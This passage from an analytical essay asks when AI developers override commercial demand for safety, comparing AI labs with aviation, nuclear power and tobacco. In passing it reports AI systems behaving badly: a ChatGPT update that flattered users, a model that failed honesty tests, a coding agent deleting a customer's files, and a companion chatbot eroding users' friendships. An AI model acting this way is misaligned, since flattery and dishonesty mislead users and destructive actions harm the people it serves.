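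Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions how much this strategy achieves. He objects that Anthropic also leads others to race toward superintelligence, and that the safety standard it sets is still far too low. He adds that job candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in, which would give rivals a false impression of how much recruits care about that practice.

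Outside assessments may show the strategy working. In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations would start similar work there. But the White House had also urged the industry to take such steps, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government rather than to Anthropic.

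Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning of trading is weak evidence, especially since the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before and were now at $98.85. Investors might also have been reacting to the proposed law, which would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

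### A government as the selector

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The models returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

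Customers would presumably have kept using Anthropic's models, so the order overrode demand, but Anthropic did not choose it. The company lost 19 days of sales of its best products, and some customers may have switched to rivals permanently. The withdrawal did not end either model line, and it resembled the shocks in Lo and Zhao's mathematical model.

A government can act as a breeder only if developers know what it selects for. That same June, an executive order set up a "voluntary framework" that gives officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result licensing in practice. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November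 2026). If developers can't tell which trait would lead to a withdrawal, they may work on good relations with officials instead of safer models.

The order also makes Anthropic's restraint in November harder to interpret. Losing its best models for 19 days had given the company a commercial reason to be cautious about releasing new ones, so its seemingly voluntary decision may partly have been an attempt to avoid another order.

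### When developers follow their rivals

Some developers have said in advance that they might lower their safeguards if a rival did so first. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of that version, though Axios had reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

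Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 made the company's adoption of its protocols depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy contained a comparable footnote in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause alone whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. Nine months later, it still delayed a training run on its own, so such clauses don't always predict what a company will do.

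A reasonable argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards on one company's AI model prevent less harm if anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from another company's model. But the clauses also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. For example, if one company's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a model that stops 60%, the first company could lower its own figure to 65% and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI's other conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

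Developers also respond to rivals in deciding what to work on and when to release it. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. This could be a coincidence, since both companies make frequent announcements. The events of December 2025 are better evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported that after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red" in a memo, telling staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

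*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, also says that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives. Companies can use the claim that they can't act alone as an excuse for not trying. But employees had less reason to exaggerate the pressure, and many of the people who would know about it signed the statement.

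Responding to competition can also make AI safer. Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who argues that the pressure to release new AI models gives companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools, and points out that successive models score better on alignment tests. This fits the reasonable assumption that customers want software to do what they ask. The evidence that competition helps is weaker for traits that customers like or can't see.

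### Aviation, nuclear power and cigarettes

Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as evidence that technologies can become safer under competition. They attribute the improvement in aviation to better physics and engineering, regulation, and passengers' demand for safety. Airlines that neglect safety can lose customers. After the 1988 bombing of its flight over Lockerbie, for example, Pan Am faced costly legal settlements over security failures, which contributed to its bankruptcy.

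Aviation also shows that competition can work against safety when a flaw is hidden. In 2011, Boeing decided to update its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, after Airbus's more efficient A320neo had begun winning orders. The updated plane, the 737 MAX, had flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft in 2019. Airlines had bought it in large numbers because it saved fuel and needed little retraining of pilots, and they couldn't easily see the flaw. The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, so the flaw did hurt it commercially, but only after people had died.

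Customers hardly select for safety in nuclear power, because electricity from a safe reactor is the same as electricity from a dangerous one. Boudry and Friederich point out that safety nevertheless improved over decades, and that nuclear power now causes few deaths per unit of energy. Regulators set strict standards, and operators had a shared interest in meeting them, since an accident at one plant could lead the public to reject every plant. Even a company that would gain little by improving safety alone could therefore gain more if every company improved. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect member companies' plants.

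Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear power. Nuclear regulators can prepare for specific, well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while AI can cause harm in many more ways. Developers also understand their models less well than engineers understand reactors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe, are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes this to the unexpected complexity that each new level of AI capability brings.

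Producers can end up selecting for a harmful trait when that trait brings customers back. Tobacco companies designed their products to be appealing and addictive, as Boudry notes, and at least one did so through methodical selection, by breeding tobacco with more nicotine. In 1994, the head of the US Food and Drug Administration told Congress that Brown & Williamson had developed a tobacco plant, called Y-1, with about twice the usual nicotine.

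Smokers who worried about their health then bought "light" cigarettes, which scored lower on machines that measured tar. Tiny holes in the filter diluted the smoke in the machine, but smokers covered the holes with their fingers or inhaled more deeply, so the danger barely changed. A test for sycophancy could mislead in the same way if it counted only obvious flattery.

AI assistants can cause obvious harm, as an aircraft crash does, or gradual harm, as cigarettes do. When a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer notices quickly and knows what to blame. If a companion chatbot slowly makes people less satisfied with their friends, they are less likely to notice or to blame the chatbot.

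### Which conditions make an override likely

Six conditions might help a developer override demand: financial slack, few rivals, visible harm, liability, coordination, and a trait the developer can measure. The evidence comes from a few well-known cases at two AI companies and from comparisons with older industries. It is also biased, because companies announce restraint more readily than they admit to releasing a model despite their doubts.

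Financial slack probably helps a developer override demand, but it doesn't have to come from profits. Anthropic had an operating loss in the quarter before it announced its delay, though it had access to investors' money. A developer about to run out of cash would find it harder to postpone a product. None of these cases involves such a developer, so they can't show how much slack is needed.

The number of rivals seems to matter less than how easily customers can leave. Boeing had only one large competitor in airliners, but that competitor's success was enough to make Boeing rush. A few large companies sold most American cigarettes, but having few rivals did not make them careful. Anthropic delayed its training run even though several rivals were only months behind.

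Having few rivals also makes coordination easier, which can serve either purpose. Nuclear operators inspected one another's plants, and from the 1950s tobacco companies worked together to cast doubt on evidence that smoking causes cancer. AI developers could similarly agree on a common safety standard or on a common argument against regulation. Coordination therefore helps only if outsiders can check what the developers have agreed to and whether they keep to it.

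Companies and regulators are more likely to correct harm when it is visible. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days, when the flattery was obvious to anyone who used ChatGPT, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash. By contrast, lung cancer appeared decades after people started smoking, and cigarette sales kept growing long after the first strong evidence of harm. But visible harm usually hurts sales too, which makes it harder to tell whether a developer who corrects it is overriding demand or following it.

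Liability similarly turns harm to other people into a cost for the developer, which makes restraint more profitable and reduces the need for an override. But it can come very late. American tobacco companies won nearly every lawsuit for about four decades before agreeing in 1998 to pay the states more than $200 billion over 25 years. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness but thinks liability can't ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, because the incentives are misaligned. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.

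Of the possible conditions for overriding demand, these cases best support the developer being able to measure the trait. In April 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave favourable user reactions more weight than its testers' vague unease. In September 2026, it cancelled a release after the model failed its honesty tests. The models and circumstances also differed in other ways, so the tests may not fully explain the different outcomes. But a failed test gives researchers definite evidence to weigh against a sales forecast. The measurement also has to capture the harm itself, which the tar machines did not.
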